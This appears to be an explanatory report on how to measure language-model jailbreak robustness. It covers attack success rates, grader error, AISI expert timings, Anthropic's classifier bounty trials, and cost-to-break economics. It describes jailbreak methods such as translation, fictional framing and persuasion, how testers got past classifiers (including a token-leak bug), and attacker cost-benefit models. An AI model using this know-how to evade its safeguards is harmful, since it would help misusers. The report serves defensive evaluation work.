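# Measuring jailbreak robustness when a single skilled attacker reliably wins

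## What is a jailbreak, and how is resistance to one usually scored?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to give help its safeguards should block. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from enormous quantities of text, and some of what they learn would be useful to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which include any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Jailbreak robustness is how well those safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them. Researchers usually report it as a single percentage, the attack success rate.

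### What stands between a request and an answer

After a model has learned from its training text, the developer trains it further to decline dangerous requests, then places classifiers around it as another safeguard. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about its Claude Fable 5 model, describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for something dangerous, or when the model starts to produce it, and block the response. Because classifiers miss some dangerous content, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this over-blocking a safety margin. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate users.

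Developers also use safeguards that work after the fact, such as searching their records for patterns of abuse that would not show up in a single exchange. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Developers can ban users as a last resort. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may disable an account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

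GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, includes two measures that take effect earlier: filtering dangerous material out of the training text and controlling who gets access to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of access control. The two models have identical weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a model. Fable is open to the general public and has the fuller safeguards, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly.

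A robustness result applies only to the set of safeguards that were switched on during the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited the improvement to new training methods. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the production classifiers, and the company notes that they measure only one layer of safeguards. A real attacker would also have to get past the other layers.

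All of this assumes a closed model, which the developer runs on its own computers and users reach through an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run a copy without the company's classifier or an account it could ban, and can retrain that copy until it stops refusing. A low attack success rate on an open-weight model therefore applies only to users who leave its safeguards in place. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which analyses how researchers score jailbreaks, excludes attacks that rely on access to the weights because they need a different experimental set-up.

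### Kinds of jailbreak and kinds of attack

A narrow jailbreak works only on particular requests or tasks, whereas a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. Studies set different thresholds for "universal". Anthropic also recognises minor jailbreaks, which only get the model to answer requests inside the safety margin. It classed the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 as minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. What counts as a jailbreak is also disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

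A static attack stays the same whatever the model does, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the model's answers. OpenAI tested Astra against both. For the static test, it had other AI models write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, then gave the same prompts to Astra. The earlier models scored worse, as expected, since the prompts were written to beat them. To check that Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it saw in training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that was not used in that training. In the adaptive test, attackers could probe Astra, read its replies and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI scored this test by attempt budget, so with a budget of n attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

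The static test is easy to repeat and good for checking that fixed vulnerabilities stay fixed. It is a poor predictor of how well a person would do if they saw the refusals and kept trying.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

A researcher computes an attack success rate by running the attack on a list of harmful requests and having a human or automated grader mark each answer as a success or a failure. Most commonly, the rate is the share of requests for which at least one of up to K answers is marked a success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate measures how many goals were reached, regardless of how many attacks it took to reach them.

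Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the second had only one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to the smaller Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with the model's randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies did not use identical graders, so the five-point gap is approximate, but it leaves little of the success rate to attribute to the jailbreak's design.

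In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested the problem directly in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using eight attacks, three small open-weight models and 50 requests. On one of the models, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in fiction. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack only one. When the researchers capped both at five answers, the fiction attack's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

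Shared benchmarks do not solve this problem. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that standard sets of requests and standard graders still leave each attack with its own search budget. A single success rate also does not show how much an attack depends on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, therefore want researchers to report the spread of results across variants of the same attack.

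The choice of requests can distort the figure just as badly. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in its political category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not. The study that compiled the set had reported success rates above 80% in that category, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that the models were breaking the rules.

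The choice of grader affects the score most. Nguyen and colleagues scored their attacks in three ways. The crudest searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. The next uses a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third uses a language model with written criteria to assess whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives the average over the three target models.

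| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under both the refusal-phrase check and the trained classifier, but last under the written criteria. The rankings differ because Vicuna often translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping, as it did in 31 of the 50 final answers the researchers read. The scores under the written criteria are not ground truth either, because Nguyen and colleagues did not validate that grader independently, and some of the attacks used the grader's language model to construct their prompts.

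Grading errors follow a simple formula. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take two models that both give way to half of all attacks, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. If it recognises 76% of successes and passes 16% of failures on the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If the figures are 90% and 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe and is not. Repeated attempts make matters worse, because each one gives the grader another chance to slip. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of failures, with errors independent of each other, will credit an attack with about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries at each, even if the model never gave any harmful help.

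Finally, the rate does not measure severity, since a dating tip and a working exploit each count as one success. Grading answers on how specific and convincing they are helps somewhat, but a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong. How much a correct answer matters also depends on what the attacker could have found elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft scale of jailbreak severity with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

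### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the developer makes the model ten times more resistant, so that p falls to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%. Whether that is a real obstacle depends on how much time and money each attempt takes, and software that sends prompts automatically may need very little of either.

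Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they put 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. When they asked each question once, none of the three graders found a successful answer. They then asked each question 100 times in the same words. The written-criteria grader found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request next time.

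The formula applies to one request at a time, and an average across requests can mislead. An average p of 1% could mean that every request succeeds one time in a hundred, in which case about 63% of them will have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts. It could also mean that one request in a hundred succeeds every time and the rest never do, in which case the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this on Llama 2. As they made the model's output more random, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across most settings, but the rate over 49 attempts rose because many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

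Real attempts are not independent either. Each refusal gives experts some idea of where the boundary lies, so their fiftieth attempt has better odds than their first, and the formula understates their chances. Bans reduce those chances. Suppose, for illustration, that p stays at 1% and each failed attempt brings a ban with probability b of 5%. The chance of succeeding before being banned is p / (p + (1 − p)b), or about 17%, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts and no bans would be certain to succeed eventually. The attacker now needs five accounts to reach a 60% chance, so the difficulty of the jailbreak depends partly on how hard it is to open accounts. A test that runs on the bare model, with no accounts or bans, cannot measure this effect.

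Few people in the field expect any safeguard to hold forever. Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers, that of the available methods "none are wholly reliable". Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and thinks it likely that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for current safeguards. If that is right, every model would fail a yes-or-no test that sets no limit on the attacker's effort. A model that an amateur can break in an afternoon would get the same score as one that takes a skilled team months. The test would also miss differences such as the one in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where two of four leading models were broken for under $300 each and the other two held. To tell such models apart, a measure has to record how much effort the jailbreak took, how wide a range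 of requests it worked on and how much harm the answers could do.

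## How much work does it take a skilled attacker to win?

The most direct measure of the effort behind a jailbreak is how long a skilled person takes to first succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, times its own experts, who have often succeeded within a working day. Anthropic has invited hundreds of outsiders to attack its classifiers and added up their hours, and some of its trials passed a thousand hours without a universal jailbreak. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile without knowing who the attackers were, what they knew about the system and what counted as a win.

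### AISI's timings

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tried to break. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to break the second. The two times measure different work, because the expert looked up and applied a public attack to break the first system but had to invent a new one for the second. If the second attack were published, the next person might need only minutes to use it. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

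The effort also varies widely between requests and between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

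AISI attributes these gaps mainly to how much each company spends on its safeguards and where it applies them. More capable models are not much harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A figure in hours therefore applies to only one model and one kind of request, and a company that has protected its model well against biological misuse may have done little about fraud.

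In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

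AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each round's findings. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

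The times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. The requests were different, and AISI's experts had help on GPT-5.6 that no real attacker would get. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of its policy and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They also had more practice. OpenAI says that members of the four private red-teaming organisations that tested GPT-5.6 likewise bring techniques from one launch to the next. These hours cover only the time spent on the latest model, and leave out the years of work that made the result possible. AISI's tools have also improved. In February 2026 it introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers become more skilled as fast as safeguards improve, the number of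 hours stays flat even though an attacker with last year's skills would now need much longer.

Based on offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6. Astra's higher refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests is consistent with that claim, but the rate can't be converted into hours of expert work.

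### Anthropic's first trial

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large trial, which tested whether outsiders could find a universal jailbreak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when one classifier checked its inputs and another checked its outputs. The researchers received 800 applications and invited 405 people, many of them experienced jailbreakers. They counted 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

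The testers had to find one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared their answers with a list of key details from an unguarded model's answers, and passed those that scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. It paid up to $15,000 per report, told the testers how the system was built and usually let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions.

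Sharma and colleagues estimated the testers' hours from usage logs because nobody had recorded them. They divided time into blocks of equal length and counted every block in which a tester sent a query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of that range. Sharma and colleagues warn that testers may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the estimate.

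The result of zero universal jailbreaks depends on some scoring decisions. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues discounted the report because the classifier itself had worked. That makes sense in a test of classifiers, but the bug would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

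Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, so Anthropic would have counted nine universal jailbreaks if it had defined one as a jailbreak that works on most questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Testers had often asked vaguer questions and collected long answers that contained many of the listed details but few usable instructions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no tester succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

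The classifiers in this trial were also too strict for a real product, since they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but they tested it with automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours are not evidence of how robust it is.

### The public challenge of February 2025

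Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, describes the rules and results. The challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours in total. The same number of people passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out those who tried but never passed a level.

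Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's method was borderline because it needed changes for some questions and worked on the last question only after he fed the model parts of the answer. The other two got answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the criteria for a universal jailbreak. The four entrants shared $55,000.

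Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers when it discovered a weakness.

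### The next generation of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The first is Anthropic's older system, with separate classifiers for questions and answers. The second is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The third screens exchanges with a classifier that uses less compute and sends only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The fourth replaces the screening classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses almost no extra compute.

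The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak was "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it did so for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
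| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Testers averaged 114 attempts an hour, or roughly one every half-minute, so some of them were probably using scripts.

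The final design has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were no better than the two-stage design, that chance would have been nearly 50%. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and paid less for methods that worked on only some of the questions. The lower pay may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

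The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the final design on live traffic for a month. Anthropic presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which includes correct refusals, so the share wrongly refused can only be lower. The 87% drop is from the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The drop is about a third from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

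Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The time an attacker needs is therefore more informative when reported with a measure of what the jailbroken model can still do, as in AISI's results on GPT-5.6.

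### What individual jailbreakers claim

Many claims of success come from individuals who post them online. One of the best-known jailbreakers, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, said he had broken Claude Fable 5 within 48 hours of its launch, but Anthropic disputed this.

To settle such a dispute, someone with no stake in it would need to read the full answers, have a specialist check them and try the same method on many other requests. Fable 5's large safety margin makes this harder, because an attacker could truthfully claim to have got past the classifiers on a request inside the margin without having obtained anything dangerous. The public claim is some evidence that Fable 5 answered a request it should have refused, but very little evidence of a universal jailbreak.

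Davies explains how a company and its critics can both be right. The company reports strong results on biological misuse, where it has concentrated its effort, and within hours somebody posts a toxic answer on another subject that took them ten minutes to get. Sharma and colleagues list "God-Mode", one of Pliny's published methods, among the universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. It was absent from the successful attacks on the guarded system in Anthropic's first trial. This suggests that his published prompt did not work against the classifiers, but it doesn't show what he could have done with a few days to design a new one.

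The winners' results in the February 2025 challenge are much better documented. Anthropic set the questions in advance, graded the answers, compared the methods with published criteria and named the winners. It was judging attacks on its own product, so its judgement was not independent, but it had to concede a universal jailbreak under its own rules.

### What testing hours can prove

Suppose that the chance of finding a universal jailbreak is the same in every hour of testing, whoever is doing the work and however long they have been at it. If testers find r jailbreaks per hour on average, the chance of finding none in T hours is

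e^(−rT).

The chance of no success in T hours is 5% when rT, the success rate times the hours, equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A trial of T hours with no success therefore rules out any rate above 3/T at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the first trial, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so at 95% confidence they would need at least about 1,000 hours on average to find one. Using the central estimate of 4,720 hours raises this minimum to about 1,600.

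A trial with one success gives a range for the attacker's average time to success. If the true average were at the lower end, there would have been a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one success. If it were at the upper end, there would have been a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. The same method works for two or more successes.

| Trial | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Average hours needed per jailbreak (95% confidence) |
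|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 3,000 | 0 | At least 1,000 |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | 660 to 146,000 |
| Public challenge, with the borderline case | 3,700 | 2 | 510 to 15,300 |
| Final next-generation design | 1,736 | 0 | At least 580 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the range for the public challenge runs from four months of one person's time to 73 years. Anthropic's decision about the borderline entrant changes the upper end by a factor of nearly ten. The results also cannot show that the system in the first trial was stronger than the one in the challenge, because an average of 2,000 hours, for example, would fit both sets of results.

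The final next-generation design has a lower guaranteed minimum than the system in the first trial because people spent less time testing it. Proving a high minimum this way is expensive. To show that an average tester would need at least 10,000 hours, a company would have to pay for 30,000 hours of testing without a success, which is 15 people working full-time for a year.

AISI's 40-fold difference is also uncertain, because each of the two times comes from a single success. If the chance of success per hour were constant for each system, the true ratio between the two average times could be anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600. Better evidence that the second system was stronger is that a public attack broke the first, while the second required a new one.

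### Unequal skill and unequal time

The chance of success is not really constant. In the February 2025 challenge, all four successful entrants finished in the last two of seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the probability of this would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. This may be partly because Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, and anyone would have needed time to work through eight levels. But we would also expect late finishes if people learn from failure.

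That makes it misleading to add up many people's short efforts. In the first trial, 183 people spent 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 hours each (26 using the central estimate). One person working for 3,000 hours would be a much harder test. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of the older classifiers, the four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The systems differed and the times are self-reported, but they suggest that the average tester in the first trial stopped before a successful one would have finished.

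Unequal skill is an even bigger problem. Suppose that one jailbreaker in 200 can break a system in 20 hours on average, and that the other 199 never will. A company recruits 183 people at random from this population, and each works for 16.4 hours, for a total of about 3,000 hours. There is about a 60% chance that nobody succeeds, because the trial may not include an able attacker, or one who takes part may run out of time. If nobody does succeed, the company would apply the rule of three and report that a jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours. That is true of the average across the whole population, which is 4,000 hours, but the attacker the company should worry about needs only 20 hours on average.

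Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system with "substantial effort and automated tools", but they do not say how many hours this took. The paper reports no universal jailbreaks by outsiders for the final design, but it also reports no comparable attempt by those experts, so it is unclear whether that design would have stopped them.

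Choosing testers for their skill, as Anthropic tried to do in the first trial, helps only if the selection finds the few exceptional jailbreakers. Anthropic had a Claude model grade written applications, which may be a poor way to tell a very good jailbreaker from an exceptional one. Knowing how many hours each of the best testers spent and how far each got would be more useful than knowing the total hours for everyone. Ten experts who each fail after 200 hours are better evidence that a system can withstand a determined attacker than 200 people who each fail after ten hours, although both trials total 2,000 hours.

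## How can a defence that always falls still be measured?

A burglar with the right tools and enough time can open any safe, so safe testers measure how long it takes. Economists who study computer security compare how much it costs an attacker to break a system with how much the attacker stands to gain. Either measure can be used to distinguish a strong defence from a weak one, even when experts eventually beat both. The same approach suits AI safeguards, although a jailbreak is much easier to copy than a safecracker's work.

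### How safes get their ratings

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they withstand attack with specified tools. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, the TL-15 test gives two skilled testers 15 minutes to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, using tools such as drills and grinding points. The clock runs only while they work on the safe. The TL-30 test allows 30 minutes and adds cutting wheels and power saws. The retailer Safe and Vault Store says the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

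A rating also covers only the sides of the safe that the testers attack. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), they attack only the door and front face of a TL-15 or TL-30 safe. They attack the body as well if the class name ends in X6, and for the top class they also use torches and explosives. A time rating means little unless the tools are known, as UL's separate scheme for gun safes shows. According to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, the tests at the second and third levels both last ten minutes, but at the third the testers have more advanced tools and the safe fails if they make a much smaller hole.

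These times look short because the tests favour the attacker. Matt Blaze writes in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) that some US government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, yet a burglar might need an hour or more to open one in the field. He also warns that better tools could make a safe easier to open than its rating implies. The rating is mainly useful for comparing safes and deciding what other protection they need. If guards can reach a TL-15 safe ten minutes after an alarm, 15 minutes of resistance may be enough.

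Safe locks are rated separately from the safes themselves. A Group 1 lock should resist an expert who tries to work out the combination through the dial for at least 20 hours, and a Group 2M lock for up to two hours. An ordinary Group 2 lock should stop only non-experts, yet most commercial safes, including some that are very hard to force open, have Group 2 or unrated locks. The rating of a safe's steel is therefore a poor guide to how well the safe resists a burglar who knows how to work the dial.

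The TL tests measure how long it takes to open a safe whose design the burglar already understands, and leave out the time that testers spend studying it. The hours in AISI's and Anthropic's jailbreak tests instead mostly measure the work of finding a method.

### Schechter's cost to break

Stuart Schechter wanted software buyers to have a comparable measure. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), he defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already judged codes this way, by estimating what an adversary would spend on the cheapest equipment and the best known techniques. Schechter argued that companies could measure the cost for ordinary software too, by offering rewards for flaws.

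The cost to break depends on the cheapest attacker, so an average over many testers can greatly overstate it. In the earlier example of one able jailbreaker in 200, the population average of 4,000 hours would cost $600,000 at $150 an hour. The able jailbreaker needs only 20 hours, so the cost to break is closer to $3,000, plus the cost of finding them.

Schechter hoped that a credible figure would give companies a commercial reason to build safer products. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) had described what happens when buyers have no such figure, using an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers at first offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only bad cars are for sale,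 the price falls to $1,000. An AI company that pays for strong safeguards has the same problem as the owners of good cars if its customers cannot tell strong safeguards from weak ones.

The cost of breaking a system is a useful measure only when compared with the value of what the system protects. Schechter suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He added in a footnote that this assumes the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. For jailbreaks, that assumption is usually the one most likely to fail.

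### When an attack is worth the cost

An attacker who weighs costs against benefits will go ahead when

p × v > c + q × F,

where p is the chance of success, v is what success is worth to the attacker, c is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of punishment and F is the punishment expressed in money. The value v should include only what the attacker could not get as easily elsewhere.

Suppose that finding a jailbreak costs $20,000 and each use costs $5. A fraudster has a 50% chance of making $30,000 from a scheme and a 10% chance of being punished, which the fraudster would pay $50,000 to avoid. The expected gain is $15,000, and the expected cost is $20,005 plus $5,000 for the risk of punishment, so the fraud is not worth attempting. But if the same jailbreak works for repeated frauds, each one has an expected profit of $9,995 before the cost of finding the jailbreak. On average, two frauds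 would fall $10 short of covering that cost, and three would leave a profit of $9,985.

Schechter and Michael Smith worked out what repeated use is worth in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), which builds on the economist Gary Becker's model of crime. They call someone who uses the same flaw on one victim after another a serial thief. Each theft brings an expected profit of pv − qF, and there is a probability d that it also exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. If the flaw survives, the thief is back in the same position as before. The flaw's total value E therefore satisfies

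E = (pv − qF) + (1 − d)E,

which gives

E = (pv − qF) / d.

Doubling d, the chance that a jailbreak is repaired after each use, halves the jailbreak's value, even if the defender gets no better at stopping new attacks or catching the thief. In the fraud example, after subtracting the $5 cost of each use, a jailbreak is worth $39,980 when d is 25%. When d is 50%, it is worth $19,990, which is less than the $20,000 it cost to find.

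Fast repair works less well against what Schechter and Smith call a parallel thief, who automates the attack and hits many targets before anyone can fix the flaw. Each extra target still adds to the thief's risk of losing everything. If each adds one percentage point, and all targets are worth the same, the thief does best by stopping at about 50, with an even chance of losing everything. Someone who puts all their questions to a jailbroken model in one evening has a similar advantage over the company's repair team, so the company has to notice the burst of activity while it is happening.

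### Attackers who are not in it for money

Schechter and Smith's thieves avoid attacks they expect to lose money on. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists gain from causing damage even if they steal nothing valuable, and probably think they have less to lose if caught. For terrorists, v in the decision rule is very large and F may be close to zero.

Suppose someone values causing mass harm at $100 million and thinks that a jailbreak would give them a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. The expected value is $100,000, so a cost of $20,005 would not deter them. The cost would have to rise about fivefold to deter them. If they valued the harm at $10 billion, it would have to rise about 500-fold, to $10 million.

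In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) reaches a similar result with a small model in which an attacker and a defender each choose how much effort to make. If the defender's cost relative to what it has at stake is lower than the attacker's cost relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it that way. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps trying. The second case will usually apply when the attacker places enormous value on mass harm.

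An attacker who doesn't fear prison can still be stopped if finding a jailbreak takes more than they have. Someone with $5,000 and no relevant skills cannot spend $20,000 on finding one, however much they want to. For these attackers, the useful comparison is between what a jailbreak requires and the money, skill and time they have. Monitoring can also help by interrupting them before they get what they need. But several attackers may be able to split the cost of a jailbreak that none of them could afford to find alone.

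### Cost to first break and cost per use

The cost to first break is everything the attacker spends on labour, computing and fees before the first jailbreak works. The cost per use is what the attacker spends each time they apply that jailbreak again. Anderson describes the same division in the software industry, where the first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies almost nothing.

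If discovery costs D, each use costs u and the attackers use the method n times, the average cost of a use is

D/n + u.

In the illustration, a lone attacker who uses the jailbreak once pays $20,005. If 1,000 people use it once each and share the cost of discovery equally, they pay $25 each. The table shows how the average cost per use changes with the number of uses, and how it changes if the company doubles one of the two costs.

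| Number of uses | Original average | Discovery costs $40,000 | Each use costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,005 | $40,005 | $20,010 |
| 1,000 | $25 | $45 | $30 |
| 4,000 | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| 100,000 | $5.20 | $5.40 | $10.20 |

If a method is used fewer than 4,000 times, doubling the $20,000 cost of discovering it raises the average cost per attack more than doubling the $5 cost of each use does. Beyond 4,000 uses, the reverse is true. A company worried about one determined attacker should therefore focus mainly on the cost of discovery, provided the attacker has to find the method alone. If the method is already circulating, the attacker pays only $5 per use, because someone else has already paid the $20,000.

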